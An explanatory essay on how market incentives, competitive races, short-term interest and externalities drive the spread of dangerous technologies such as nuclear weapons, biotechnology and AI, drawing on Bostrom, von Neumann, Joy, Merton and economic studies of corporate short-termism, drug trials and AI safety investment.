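# How market incentives and short-term interest drive the spread of dangerous technology

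## What the argument claims

A dangerous technology is one whose use, misuse or failure could cause very large harm, whatever its benefits. One explanation for the spread of such technologies is that markets, research careers and rivalry between states reward people for developing and publishing them now, while the harm comes later or falls on someone else. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a dilemma for the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb. In this scenario, calculations show a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear explosion will ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth, and ten more years of study would settle the question. The project's leaders would like to wait, but they fear that Hitler would not, and they might well decide to go ahead with the test.

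Nobody in this story wants the disaster, and the leaders fully understand the risk. People who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) or biotechnology find the case instructive because good intentions and good information may not be enough to stop something that everyone involved would rather postpone.

### Knowledge, goods and the stages of spread

A technology spreads when it, or the knowledge behind it, reaches more people or organisations. This can happen through development, publication, sale, release, copying or theft. Dangerous knowledge, meaning findings or methods that make a dangerous technology easier to build or misuse, is usually harder to contain than any physical good. Once one country burns a tonne of uranium, no other country can burn it, but a finding used by one laboratory remains fully available to every other, and copying it costs almost nothing. Bill Joy (2000), then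 chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, drew the same contrast in *Why the future doesn't need us*. He wrote that uranium has to be mined and refined, whereas ideas "can be freely copied" and cannot be withdrawn once they are out.

Secrecy is also hard to maintain. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and later tried to persuade colleagues not to publish about it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had turned out to need only everyday materials. Explaining the danger to other physicists would have spread the knowledge, but Szilard would have persuaded few of them without giving his reasons. A government ban on nuclear research would have left idle physicists guessing at the motive. Some would have guessed right, and some of those would have told colleagues just to show that they knew. Scientists abroad would have made the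 discovery independently anyway.

In reality, the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons did get out. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after the war with help from spies, and Bostrom reports that it would have succeeded within another year or two without them. Yet in 2019 he counted only nine nuclear-armed states. He gives treaties part of the credit, and another part of the explanation is that the material for a bomb is difficult and expensive to produce. So a technology may not spread even when the knowledge does, if building it requires something scarce. Joy feared that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would have no such bottleneck. AI is a mixed case, because anyone who obtains the file containing a trained model can copy it almost for free, but training a leading model from scratch takes a huge number of specialised chips.

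It helps to divide the spread of a technology into four stages: discovery, publication, product and copying. In the nuclear case, Szilard made a discovery, tried to prevent publication, and then helped persuade the American government to turn the idea into a weapon, which the Soviet Union copied. The rewards differ from stage to stage. Credit and curiosity matter most early on, profit or military advantage matters more later, and the copier avoids much of the cost of research. Remedies differ too. Controls on uranium don't keep a finding out of the journals, and a second team can make the same discovery even if the first never publishes.

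### Structural and individual causes

A cause is structural if the same result would follow no matter who held the post, and individual if the result depends on something about that person, such as their malice or mistakes. A rough test is to imagine another competent and decent person in the same post, with the same rewards and rivals, and ask whether the decision would change.

In *Can we survive technology?*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1955) traced the crisis he expected from modern technology as a whole to geography and political organisation. The crisis, he wrote, "does not arise from accidental events or human errors". From the mid-eighteenth century to the early twentieth, industrial societies had absorbed the tensions of technical progress by expanding over more territory and into larger political units. By 1955 weapons and industry had effects on a global scale, but the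 world was still divided among separate states, and there was no more room to expand.

Bostrom separates the causes more finely. Some technologies would be dangerous because they would let the very few malicious individuals who want mass destruction cause it. In other cases, ordinary motives are enough to cause harm. A state may launch a nuclear strike because it fears that its enemy will strike first. Millions of drivers may each add a little to global warming because driving is convenient. Bostrom also allows for bad luck, where people with no coordination problem would still choose to proceed and would be wrong about the risk.

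The argument from incentives fits the cases of the frightened state and the drivers well. In the terrorist's case, it can explain only how the means to do harm became available. It doesn't explain an honest miscalculation by people who face no rival and have weighed the costs to everyone.

Real cases do not always fit a single explanation. Fear of a German bomb brought many scientists into the Manhattan Project, and that pressure would have affected almost anyone in their position. But the work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945. Joy attributes this mainly to momentum, since the first test was near. He also quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson, who said that the bomb was dropped on Japan because "nobody had the courage or the foresight to say no". If Dyson was right, a different person involved in the decision could have mattered, and the structural explanation accounts for the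 start of the project better than its end.

### The premises

Much of the argument relies on two concepts. An externality is a harm or benefit to people other than the one who makes the decision. A race is a contest in which finishing before rivals brings a larger reward.

1. Decision-makers act on near gains. Profit, promotion and military advantage are visible now, and they crowd out thought about consequences that may arrive years later.
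2. Much of the harm falls on others. It is an externality, so it barely figures in the developer's own calculation.
3. Competition punishes those who wait. Whoever pauses risks losing the prize, such as a market, a strategic lead or scientific credit, to a rival who did not.
4. Science rewards early and open publication. By convention, credit for a finding goes to whoever publishes it first.
5. With many able actors, one person's restraint changes little, because somebody else will do the same work.

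The conclusion is that dangerous technology spreads by default, which is to say, unless someone changes the rewards or blocks the way.

The first two premises would produce too much dangerous technology even if only one company were developing it, since that company would still count this year's profits and leave out most of the damage to strangers. Competition can push even people who plan ahead and would suffer the harm themselves to take the risk. Bostrom's imaginary project leaders look ten years ahead and would die in the fire along with everyone else, but competition may still lead them to run the test. Formal models of races focus on this effect of competition.

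The fourth premise is mostly about knowledge, and it is in slight tension with the third. A scientist competing for credit has to publish, but a company competing for a market often has good reason to keep its methods secret. Competition can therefore speed up development while slowing publication. The fifth premise requires more than it seems to, because the other actors must be willing as well as able, and nearly as fast. Otherwise one person's refusal delays the technology, and that delay may be quite valuable.

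The five premises do not imply that nobody can change these incentives, though that claim often accompanies the argument. The third and fifth premises suggest that a remedy would have to bind every competitor at once. An actor who holds back alone incurs a penalty and may achieve little, but a common rule would remove the penalty. The premises leave open whether governments or companies could agree on such a rule and check that others obey it, which depends on politics and technology.

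### Three statements of the argument

Von Neumann comes closest to the pessimistic answer. He argued that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone to separate them. Governments had tried to keep military science apart from open science, and he judged that they had succeeded for perhaps five years at most. That may be enough in an arms race, where a few years' lead counts, but a ban on a dangerous technology would have to last. Because the harmful techniques are so close to the useful ones and have military value, a ban would also reward cheating, creating what von Neumann called a "competitive premium on infringement". It would therefore need worldwide enforcement, which would be possible only if the world had already solved its political conflicts. He also thought that prohibition went against the whole spirit of industrial civilisation and that only a catastrophe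 could change this. Judging by how fast industry recovered in the countries that suffered worst, even the Second World War had not done so.

Von Neumann's conclusion, "For progress there is no cure," is less fatalistic than it sounds. He rejected bans on particular technologies and any automatic safeguard, and recommended a long series of small, correct decisions. He also thought that ending war as an instrument of national policy would be a far better solution than prohibition, though he doubted that the wish for it would last. Ending war would change incentives greatly. His essay relies on reasoning and experience, not systematic evidence, and some of its forecasts failed. He suggested that energy might be free within a few decades and that deliberate control of the climate would probably begin on a vast scale. His point about the premium on cheating does not depend on those forecasts and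 has held up best.

Forty-five years later, Joy applied the argument to companies instead of states. Governments had developed nuclear, biological and chemical weapons largely in their own laboratories, but corporations were developing the new technologies for sale, under what he described as the "financial incentives and competitive pressures" of global capitalism. He added that publicising the dangers was not profitable, so the market also supplied warnings poorly. These are commercial versions of the first and third premises. Joy expected the difference to make control harder, because an inspector can distinguish a weapons plant from a power station more easily than they can distinguish a dangerous use of genetic engineering from a profitable one.

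He rejected the idea that control was impossible, but wrote of the newer technologies that "we aren't trying yet." He called for relinquishment, which meant limiting how far people develop the most dangerous technologies and pursue certain kinds of knowledge. As an example, he pointed to the United States, which had given up biological weapons without waiting for its rivals.

Parts of Joy's essay also fit the incentive argument badly. He describes a "rapture of discovery" in which engineers fail to look ahead, and he quotes Dyson, who found the glitter of nuclear weapons irresistible as a scientist. People who feel that pull would do some of the work without pay or competitors. One can stretch the first premise to cover this motive, since the pleasure of solving a problem is also a short-term gain, but a tax or a change in publication rules would do little to weaken it. Joy, like von Neumann,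 also got the timing wrong. He thought the breakthrough to molecular assemblers, machines that would build objects molecule by molecule, would quite likely come within twenty years, but it did not.

Bostrom, whose version is the most exact, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and humanity cannot put a ball back. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

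The default condition has three features. States cannot reliably prevent individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. The world has no dependable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where national security is at stake. Human motives also vary, so that many people and governments act largely for money, power, status or convenience, and a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Much of this description restates the incentive argument, in which self-interested actors compete, their actions harm outsiders, and no higher authority can impose a common rule.

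Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. He calls a general halt to technology "exceedingly unpromising", because inventive activity would have to nearly stop everywhere. But he defends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development. The scientist Michael Nielsen quotes this passage at length in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023). The approach makes sense even if every possible technology will arrive eventually, since a vaccine is more useful if it arrives before the disease.

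### Does the urn assume too much?

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without seeing what is coming. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that this picture makes invention random from the outset, and so already "anarchic" in much the same sense as the world order Bostrom describes. The three features of the default condition matter only once a dangerous technology exists. A stronger version of the objection would be that, by using the urn, Bostrom assumes what he should prove, that nobody can steer invention, leaving only policing and world governance. Ćirković does not go quite that far. He asks why societies should wait for the threat to appear before they act, and he presents his proposals as additions to Bostrom's framework. The main one is a map of possible technologies and their connections, like the "tech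 tree" in a strategy game, which would show the dangerous branches before anyone reaches them.

This seems a fair criticism of the metaphor. It is a weaker objection to the hypothesis, whose wording mentions no urn, and differential technological development is already a policy for steering invention. It is weaker still against the argument from incentives, which never held that invention is random. According to that argument, rewards constantly steer invention towards areas that competitors might jointly prefer to avoid. A map would show competitors where the danger lies without giving any of them a reason to stay away, and Ćirković grants that it could not guarantee a safe arrival. It might even attract people to the danger. Nielsen remarks that early warnings about AI seem to have inspired several "very power-oriented people" to start what became the leading AI companies. This is only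 his impression, and he gives no evidence for it, but the possibility is awkward for anyone who proposes to publish a catalogue of dangers.

Nielsen coins the term "Friendly World Hypothesis" for the rival view that technology is extremely unlikely ever to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if the semi-anarchic condition persists. Someone who believes this can favour fast, open science, with occasional government bans on bad products such as leaded petrol. Nielsen says he implicitly held this view for most of his life but now doubts that it justifies open, aggressive research forever.

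The five premises could hold in either world, because they concern how readily technologies spread and leave open how many of them could ruin a civilisation. In a friendly world, the same incentives would still produce pollution, accidents and weapons, but on a scale that people could survive and correct. Nielsen thinks it unwise to rely on altruism alone for collective safety, because the current market undersupplies safety. He would like self-interest to favour protective technology, but admits that he struggles with how to arrange this.

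## Acting for immediate interest

In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the sociologist Robert Merton tried to explain why deliberate acts so often have results that nobody planned. One of his explanations, the "imperious immediacy of interest", comes close to the premise that near gains crowd out thought about later consequences. It covers cases where someone cares so much about the expected, immediate result of an act that they never consider its other results. The interest can be almost anything, from a bodily need to a profit, and the outcome may even be good. For example, Merton cites Adam Smith's investor, who looks only for the best return on his capital and unintentionally raises the income of the whole society.

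Merton kept this apart from ignorance and error. An ignorant person lacks the knowledge to foresee the outcome, either because nobody has it or because finding out would take too long. Someone in error has thought about the outcome and got it wrong, often by assuming that what worked before will work again. Under immediacy of interest the knowledge may be within easy reach, but the person doesn't look. Merton saw an irony in this, since people who badly want something have every reason to study the situation carefully, and the strength of the wish is what stops them. (He also listed two further sources: values that seem to demand an act whatever follows from it, and predictions that change people's behaviour and so defeat themselves.)

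When manufacturers began using chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930, nobody knew that these gases would damage the ozone layer, and a more patient industry would have made the same mistake. The makers of leaded petrol, however, went ahead in the 1920s despite warnings from public health experts. More research can reveal unknown harms, but it will do little when people ignore the research they already have. Andrews points out in *Better anticipating unintended consequences* that a failure to foresee harm can look like a moral lapse when the actual problem is competence or incentives.

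Merton's category is narrower than the premise, though, because it covers only people who never consider the later harm. Others may consider it, give it little weight and go ahead, which is a different failing and sometimes not a failing.

### From preference to norm

Merton described a preference for near gains in the mind of the person who acts, but this preference becomes a norm when other people expect it and penalise those who depart from it. Investors sell the shares of a company that misses its forecast, and its board may then replace the chief executive. A funder may drop a project that has produced nothing in three years, and a hiring committee may pass over a candidate with few recent papers. A company therefore cannot solve the problem just by hiring more patient managers, because under such a norm a patient person will either behave impatiently or risk losing the post to someone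 who does.

The closest psychological research concerns self-interest in general. In *The norm of self-interest* (2001, first published in 1999), Miller proposed that people in Western cultures believe self-interest is and ought to be a powerful motive, and therefore act and talk as though they cared more about their material interests than they do.

Ylikoski (2022), in *Understanding the norm of self-interest*, explains how such a belief could sustain itself. People expect payment to attract many more blood donors, but say it would hardly affect their own decision. Someone who would gladly cooperate holds back because they expect others to be selfish, which gives those others one more example of a person not cooperating. Listeners usually take a selfish reason at face value but suspect that an unselfish one hides something, so people pass off generous acts as selfish or avoid them altogether.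 In trust games, one player hands over money and hopes that another will return a fair share. Between 80 and 90 per cent of recipients do so, but the players deciding whether to trust them typically expect only 45 to 60 per cent to. Players discover their mistake when they trust someone who cheats them, but not when they refuse to trust someone who would have returned a fair share.

The evidence is mixed. Ylikoski describes experiments by Nicholas Epley and David Dunning in which participants predicted their peers' behaviour fairly well but overestimated their own generosity, nearly the reverse of what Miller's theory suggests. Epley and Dunning thought both results could be right if people exaggerate the selfishness of others mainly when the rewards are remote. Buchter argues in *Promoting social norms* that microeconomics textbooks spread a norm of self-interest. Economics students do often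 behave more selfishly than others, but researchers have not settled whether the courses make them selfish or selfish people choose the courses.

Miller's norm also concerns whose interest counts, not when the benefit arrives. Someone saving for a pension is self-interested but very patient. The point about excuses probably applies to short-term interest too. A chief executive who delays a product "to protect our reputation" will get a better hearing than one who delays it for the sake of people who will be alive in fifty years.

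The timing of the penalties strengthens the norm. Andrews notes that a lawsuit usually needs evidence of harm to succeed, and that legislators and regulators also tend to wait for it. Any penalty for hurrying may therefore come years later, when the manager may have left the company, while a penalty for delaying may come at the next earnings announcement.

### Discounting, present bias and short tenure

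People use "short-term thinking" for three things that have different causes. One is discounting at a steady rate, which is standard practice in finance. If the rate is *r*, a harm *H* that will happen in *t* years counts today as

*H* / (1 + *r*)^*t*

At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, a harm of 100 in 20 years counts as about 15 today, compared with about 55 at 3 per cent. Someone who discounts at a steady rate has considered the harm and does not change plans merely because time has passed. Discounting makes sense for a company's own money, since a pound invested today should be worth more later. Whether anyone should discount other people's deaths in the same way is an ethical question that cannot be settled by looking at the return on capital.

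Present bias is an extra weight on whatever happens now. Economists often write it as

*U* = *u*₀ + *β*(*δu*₁ + *δ*²*u*₂ + *δ*³*u*₃ + …)

Here *u*₀ is the benefit now, *u*₁ is the benefit in a year and so on, and *δ* is the ordinary yearly discount factor, equal to 1/(1 + *r*). A present-biased person has a *β* of less than 1, which reduces everything in the future by the same proportion, whether it is one year away or thirty.

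Suppose a company can release a product next year for a gain of 100, or test it for another year and release it the year after for a gain of 120. Let *δ* be 0.95 and *β* be 0.7. Today, the early release is worth 0.7 × 0.95 × 100, or about 67, and the tested release is worth 0.7 × 0.95² × 120, or about 76, so the company plans to test. A year later, the early release would bring its gain immediately, so it is worth the full 100, while the tested release is worth 0.7 × 0.95 × 120, or about 80. The company drops the test, though it has learned nothing new. If *β* were 1, it would have kept to the plan, because testing would have been worth more in both years (108 against 95, then 114 against 100).

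An executive who expects to leave office in five years may weigh harms in each of those years equally and ignore any that come later. A harm of 100 would then count as 100 in year four but as nothing in year 20.

All three can lead to the same rushed release, so they are hard to tell apart from outside. But a present-biased company that understood its own weakness would welcome a rule committing it to the test in advance, while one that discounts the future at a steady rate would have no use for such a rule. The departing executive might care more about what happened after they left if part of their pay depended on it.

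### What executives say they would give up

The best-known evidence on companies comes from *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005), which draws on a survey of financial executives at 401 companies, most of them chief financial officers, and interviews with 20 executives. Asked what their company might do if it looked likely to miss its earnings target near the end of a quarter, about 80 per cent of those surveyed said it would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55 per cent said it would delay a new project even at a small sacrifice in value. Only 8 per cent said it would change its accounting assumptions, which would leave its operations unchanged but attract auditors' scrutiny.

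The executives also considered a hypothetical company whose capital costs 12 per cent a year and which could invest in a project that returns 16 per cent and is no riskier than the rest of the business. On average, they put the chance that the company would take the project at 80 per cent if it would still meet the analysts' forecast exactly, but at 59 per cent if it would miss the forecast by ten cents a share. The average for a ten-cent miss was about 51 per cent among technology companies, though they made up a small part of the sample. In answer to a separate question, 78 per cent of the executives said that they would give up some value for smoother earnings. Of all the executives, 52 per cent would make a small sacrifice, 24 per cent a moderate one and 2 per cent a large one.

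These are answers to hypothetical questions, and only about one in ten of the executives approached responded. Those who resented quarterly targets may have been more likely to reply. But Graham and colleagues argue that executives would be reluctant to admit to destroying value, so the true figures could be higher. A follow-up paper, *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2006), estimated that companies lose more value through legal efforts to hit targets than shareholders had lost in the high-profile frauds of the time.

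The executives' reasons fit a norm better than personal impatience. More than three-quarters agreed that managers want to hit targets partly out of concern for their outside reputation, and in interviews executives seemed to worry more about their careers than their bonuses. One said, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job." Many thought hitting the target was the lesser evil, because investors would read a small miss as a sign of hidden trouble. If every well-run company can find an extra cent or two when it needs to, a company that fails to do so looks badly run, so even an executive who privately cares about the next twenty years has to hit the target.

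Research is one of the first things that the surveyed companies would cut, so pressure for quarterly earnings might slow a risky invention that is years from sale. The same pressure threatens maintenance and testing, which protect people from products already in use. Its overall effect on danger depends on which kind of spending companies cut first, which the survey did not cover.

### Drugs that take too long to test

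Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, studied what drug companies did in practice. They chose cancer because a company normally has to show that its drug extends life, which takes much longer when patients would survive for years anyway. They compared two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. One tested a treatment for advanced disease, took three years and had a private sponsor. The other tested a treatment for early-stage disease, took 18 years and relied on the National Cancer Institute, a US government agency.

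The three economists matched a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with patients' survival rates for 201 combinations of cancer type and stage. Cancers that had spread to distant parts of the body, with a five-year survival rate of about 10 per cent, had nearly 12,000 trials. Cancers still confined to one place, with a survival rate of about 70 per cent, had about 6,000. Fewer than 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer. Across the whole sample, cancers with a survival rate 10 percentage points higher had, on average, 8.7 per cent fewer trials.

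Early cancers might also attract fewer trials because they offer fewer scientific openings or because their patients want new drugs less. Leukaemias and lymphomas allow a test of this. Regulators often accept blood counts and similar measures as proof that a drug for these cancers works, so a trial need not wait to see how long patients live. Budish and colleagues found that trials for these cancers did not become fewer as survival improved. Survival has also risen more for these cancers than for others, according to a summary by the American Economic Association. The three economists then compared sponsors. Publicly funded trials favoured quick results too, as one would expect because everybody would like a cure sooner, but privately funded trials did so significantly more.

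They estimate that Americans diagnosed in 2003 alone lost about 890,000 years of life because of the delays. That figure depends on assumptions about how many more trials faster approval would have brought and how much those trials would have helped. Applied Clinical Trials' *Biases in Characterization of Oncology Trials for Policy Decisions* argues that the registry behind the data holds a non-random subset of all trials. This would undermine the main result if the registry missed early-stage trials more often than late-stage ones. The same pattern appears among drugs that regulators approved, which is somewhat reassuring.

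The study is weaker as evidence of impatience, because patents could produce the same pattern. A US patent lasts 20 years, and drug companies usually apply for it before trials begin. A drug that needs three years of trials has 17 years of protected sales, while one that needs 18 years of trials has two. Even a company that did not discount the future would choose the first drug. In the economists' model, a company may also discount the future more heavily than society does, and the two effects reinforce each other, but the data cannot show how much each contributes. Drug Discovery News quoted Heidi Williams as saying that the finding "doesn't mean that the private firms are doing anything wrong", given their incentives.

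Safety research, like cancer prevention, often takes a long time, and its successes are hard to sell because they are disasters that do not happen. If companies neglect slow research even when it could bring them a patent and a large market, they will probably neglect it more when it offers neither.

### Is short-termism common?

Budish and colleagues remarked in 2015 that there was little evidence to support or refute the idea of corporate short-termism. Economists have since found it in some places but not in others. *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist, 2015) compared American companies listed on the stock market with similar private ones. The listed companies invested less and responded less to new opportunities, especially in industries where share prices react strongly to earnings news. *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*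 (Shai Bernstein, 2015) compared companies that completed a stock market listing with companies that applied for one and withdrew. The quality of the listed companies' own inventions fell and some of their best inventors left, but the companies also bought more inventions from outside. Owners with short horizons could explain this, but so could easier access to money for acquisitions.

Stephen Terry's *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (2023) tests for the behaviour that the financial executives had described. Companies that only just met analysts' profit forecasts had lower growth in research spending than companies that only just missed them. The two groups should otherwise be much alike, so the difference is good evidence that some managers cut research to reach the target. In Terry's model, though, the pressure to meet forecasts also discourages managers from spending shareholders' money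 in their own interest.

Steven Kaplan, the main sceptic of the claim that companies are too focused on the short term, noted in *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2018) that critics had been making it since about 1980. If they were right, he argued, decades of neglected investment should have reduced corporate profits by then, but it had not. Investors had also kept putting money into venture capital funds, which back young companies and may take ten years to produce a return.

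Kaplan's evidence and Terry's are compatible. A manager can cut a research budget to improve one quarter's results even if companies across the economy still plan for the next decade. Kaplan's test is also a poor guide to danger, because it measures harm by the companies' own later profits. A company that cut its safety work could easily pass the test if other people bore the consequences.

### Patient people who hurry anyway

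Bostrom's imaginary project leaders look ten years ahead but may still run the test because they fear a rival. A company that gives the future as much weight as the present faces the same pressure if another year of testing would mean losing the market to a competitor.

More patience may not help, because it raises the present value of future profits as well as future harms. Suppose a market position would bring in 10 a year forever. Cutting the discount rate from 10 to 3 per cent raises the present value of that position from 100 to about 333, and the present value of a harm of 100 in 20 years from 15 to 55. Both grow between three- and fourfold, so the balance between them hardly changes. A company that plans decades ahead also has more reason to fight for a market it might hold that long. In one formal model of an AI race, discounting plays only a small part.

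The behavior of AI investors also fits the premise poorly. Google bought the AI company DeepMind in 2014, and DeepMind did not report a profit until 2020. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has told investors that it would be wise to regard their money "in the spirit of a donation". Some of these investors may have hoped to sell their stakes early at a higher price, which requires less patience. But the price rises only if somebody believes in the distant gain, and anyone applying a strict short-term test would have invested elsewhere.

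At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a gain ten years away keeps about 39 per cent of its value, and a harm ten years away is discounted equally. Discounting therefore does not explain why an investor would count the gain and overlook the harm. The harm may fall mostly on strangers, or the investor may doubt that it will happen or expect a rival to cause it anyway. Merton's immediacy of interest could also explain the oversight, because a person can want a distant gain so much that they never ask what else might come with it. A lower discount rate would not correct that failure of attention.

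Impatience helps explain why a company drops a planned test or postpones slow safety research to meet a launch date or a quarterly target, but it is a poor explanation for the decision to spend ten years and a great deal of money building the technology. More patient investors might give safety teams more time, but they would also be more willing to fund dangerous projects that a short-sighted market would abandon.

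## When the harm falls on others

A company that values future losses as much as present ones can still spend far too little on safety if most of the damage would fall on outsiders. Suppose that a firm worth 10 billion dollars sells a product with a 1 per cent chance of causing 1,000 billion dollars of damage. The expected damage is 1 per cent of 1,000 billion, or 10 billion, so society would gain from spending 2 billion to remove the risk. But the firm's owners can lose at most the whole firm, so their expected loss is 1 per cent of 10 billion, or 0.1 billion, and removing the risk is worth no more than that to them.

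These owners are patient and well informed, but they leave the damage out of their calculation because it is an externality. The law may not make them pay for harm to strangers. Even if it did, the firm could not pay out more than it owns, so other people would still bear everything above the first 10 billion. If the chance of an accident is *p*, the damage is *H* and the firm is worth a smaller amount *V*, society expects to lose *p* × *H*, while the owners expect to lose at most *p* × *V*. In this example, the owners' expected loss is at most one hundredth of society's.

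The cap also distorts the choice between safety measures. An accident that costs 10 billion and one that costs 1,000 billion would both wipe out the firm, so the owners would pay the same to prevent either. They would also accept the risk for a launch that adds 0.5 billion to profits, because that is five times what they expect to lose. A company worth 1,000 billion could lose the full amount of the damage if courts held it responsible, so giant companies have better incentives than start-ups in this respect. No company is large enough to cover the end of a civilisation. Its owners might also be cautious because such a disaster could kill them, which this calculation leaves out, but they would be weighing their own lives and not those of eight billion other people.

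### Harms that are hard to pin on anyone

In practice the owners' stake may be much smaller than 0.1 billion. Companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace to their source, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to prepare (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

If investigators have only an even chance of tracing the accident to the firm, the owners' expected loss falls from 100 million dollars to 50 million. If the accident would also happen 20 years from now and the owners discount at 10 per cent a year, the expected loss falls further, to about 7 million today. Diffuse harm also weakens the incentive. A loss of 100 dollars to each of 50 million people adds up to 5 billion, but hardly any of them would find it worth suing alone.

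Harm from AI is especially hard to trace to whoever caused it. One company trains a model, another builds an application on it, a third offers the application to the public, and a user types the request that leads to harm. The developer usually keeps its training data and much of its risk assessment private, so a victim may lack the evidence to show which of them made the mistake. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an AI system that produces sexual images of a real person without consent. The person in the picture is harmed, while the user who requested it has no reason to complain.

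A company that cared only about its own losses would do little about the largest risks to strangers. Yet Bengio and colleagues report that 12 AI companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing severe risks from their models, and that most of these plans cover biological weapons or cyberattacks. Managers and employees evidently respond to something besides expected losses, whether conscience, reputation or fear of regulation. It is less clear how far they respond, because the plans are mostly voluntary, outsiders have done little to check whether companies follow them, and companies kept some earlier voluntary commitments much better than others.

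### What the market pays people to invent

Externalities affect what people invent as well as how carefully companies sell it. Daron Acemoglu's *Distorted Innovation* (2023) models an economy in which scientists choose between two technologies that do similar jobs, such as fossil fuels and renewable energy. Scientists earn the profits from the machines they invent. If nobody has to pay for the damage that fossil fuels do, dirty machines sell as well as if they were harmless, and too many scientists work on them. Advances in a field also make further advances there easier, so an early bias can reinforce itself.

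Acemoglu finds a similar distortion where profit margins differ. Treatments for late-stage disease tend to have higher mark-ups than prevention, and they attract more research than their benefits justify. One melanoma drug was launched in the United States at a price of $120,000 for a course that extends life by about four months. Higher mark-ups are therefore another reason, besides patents and slow trials, why companies neglect early-stage cancer. Researchers' tastes may matter too. Acemoglu suggests that many AI researchers most admire systems that match human performance, which favours automation over tools that help people work.

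He concludes from data on automation, health care and energy that the distortions could be substantial, though he calls the evidence only suggestive. He does not want officials to choose inventions, because he thinks competing companies and scientists are better at experimenting. He would instead correct for measurable harms and mark-ups. That works better for carbon emissions than for a discovery with several uses. As he notes, the same advances in chemistry led to synthetic fertiliser and the mass production of explosives, and a charge on the research itself could not have discouraged one without the other.

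Markets can misdirect research even when inventors receive exactly what their work is worth to society. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) shows this with two researchers and two unsolved problems. Suppose solving the first problem is worth 3 and solving the second is worth 1.5. A researcher working alone on either has a 3/8 chance of success, while two working on the same problem have only a 1/2 chance between them, because they partly duplicate each other's efforts. If they split up, the expected value of their work is 3/8 × 3 + 3/8 × 1.5, or about 1.69. If both work on the first problem, the expected value is only 1.5. But each then expects to earn half of that, 0.75, and would earn only 0.56 by moving to the second problem, so both stay on the first.

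The crowding grows worse when researchers can move on to new problems. A valuable problem would keep its value if everyone left it until later, but a researcher who waits may see a rival solve it first. Hopenhayn and Squintani conclude that competitors solve the best problems too soon. In one rough calculation that leaves out these timing effects, the best allocation of researchers produces up to about 20 per cent more value than the market's. Patents do not help, because they reward people for solving a problem but give nobody the right to reserve an unsolved one.

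The two economists assume that every solution is beneficial, so their model cannot show that markets favour danger. If the solution to a fashionable problem is dangerous, though, it will arrive earlier than even a society that ignored the danger would choose. The same crowding draws people away from unfashionable fields, some of which may also be dangerous. Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, find a different bias, towards discoveries that are easy but less valuable. To correct it, a policy would have to account for inventions that people could have made but did not, which would be hard for a patent office to do.

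### When competition pays for safety

Competition can also increase spending on safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a market in which one provider supplies an AI model to several client firms that compete with each other. The clients might be travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Each accident costs the agency money, through a fine or a damaged reputation. Events follow in four stages:

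1. The provider decides how much to spend on safety training, which improves the model for every client.
2. Each client bargains separately with the provider over the fee.
3. Each client decides how much safety training to add for its own use, perhaps with its private data.
4. The clients decide how much to produce and compete for customers.

A client's cost for each unit it sells is

*c* = *a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*^*ρ*)^*β*

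Here *k* is the amount of safety data the client uses, and *n* is the amount the provider uses. The exponent *ρ* lies between 0 and 1 because the provider's data suits the client's task less well. More data means fewer accidents, at a rate that depends on *β*. The cost *a* would remain even with a perfectly trained model.

Tsoy solves the game from the last stage backwards. A client with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it sells more, and it takes some of those sales from rivals. When it decides on its safety spending in the third stage, it counts the captured sales as a gain. For the industry as a whole they are not a gain, since one agency's new customer is another's lost one, and a cartel of agencies would therefore spend less. Tsoy's formulas imply that a small cut in costs is worth more to a client than to the industry by a factor of

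(2 + *γ*(*m* − 2)) / (2 − *γ*)

where *m* is the number of clients and *γ*, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their products are. With five clients and a *γ* of 0.5, the factor is about 2.3. If *β* is 1, each client's model then receives about 50 per cent more safety training than a cartel would choose. Taking value from rivals is what overcrowds research in Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, but here it pays for safety.

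However, more competitors do not always make products safer, because extra clients reduce each client's profits and therefore its own safety spending. Clients can also spend more than a cartel would without spending too much. When Tsoy includes the benefits consumers get from the products, clients overspend only if competition is intense. With a *γ* of 0.5, that would require more than seven clients.

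The provider's position is weaker. Its safety training helps every client at once, but it can recover the cost only through fees, and it has already spent the money when bargaining starts. Suppose clients pay a subscription, both sides bargain equally well and *ρ* is 0.5. The provider then receives half of what its training is worth to the clients. As long as the clients also do some training of their own, the provider uses only a quarter of the safety data that would maximise everyone's combined profit. The clients would gain by jointly paying for more, but each negotiates alone.

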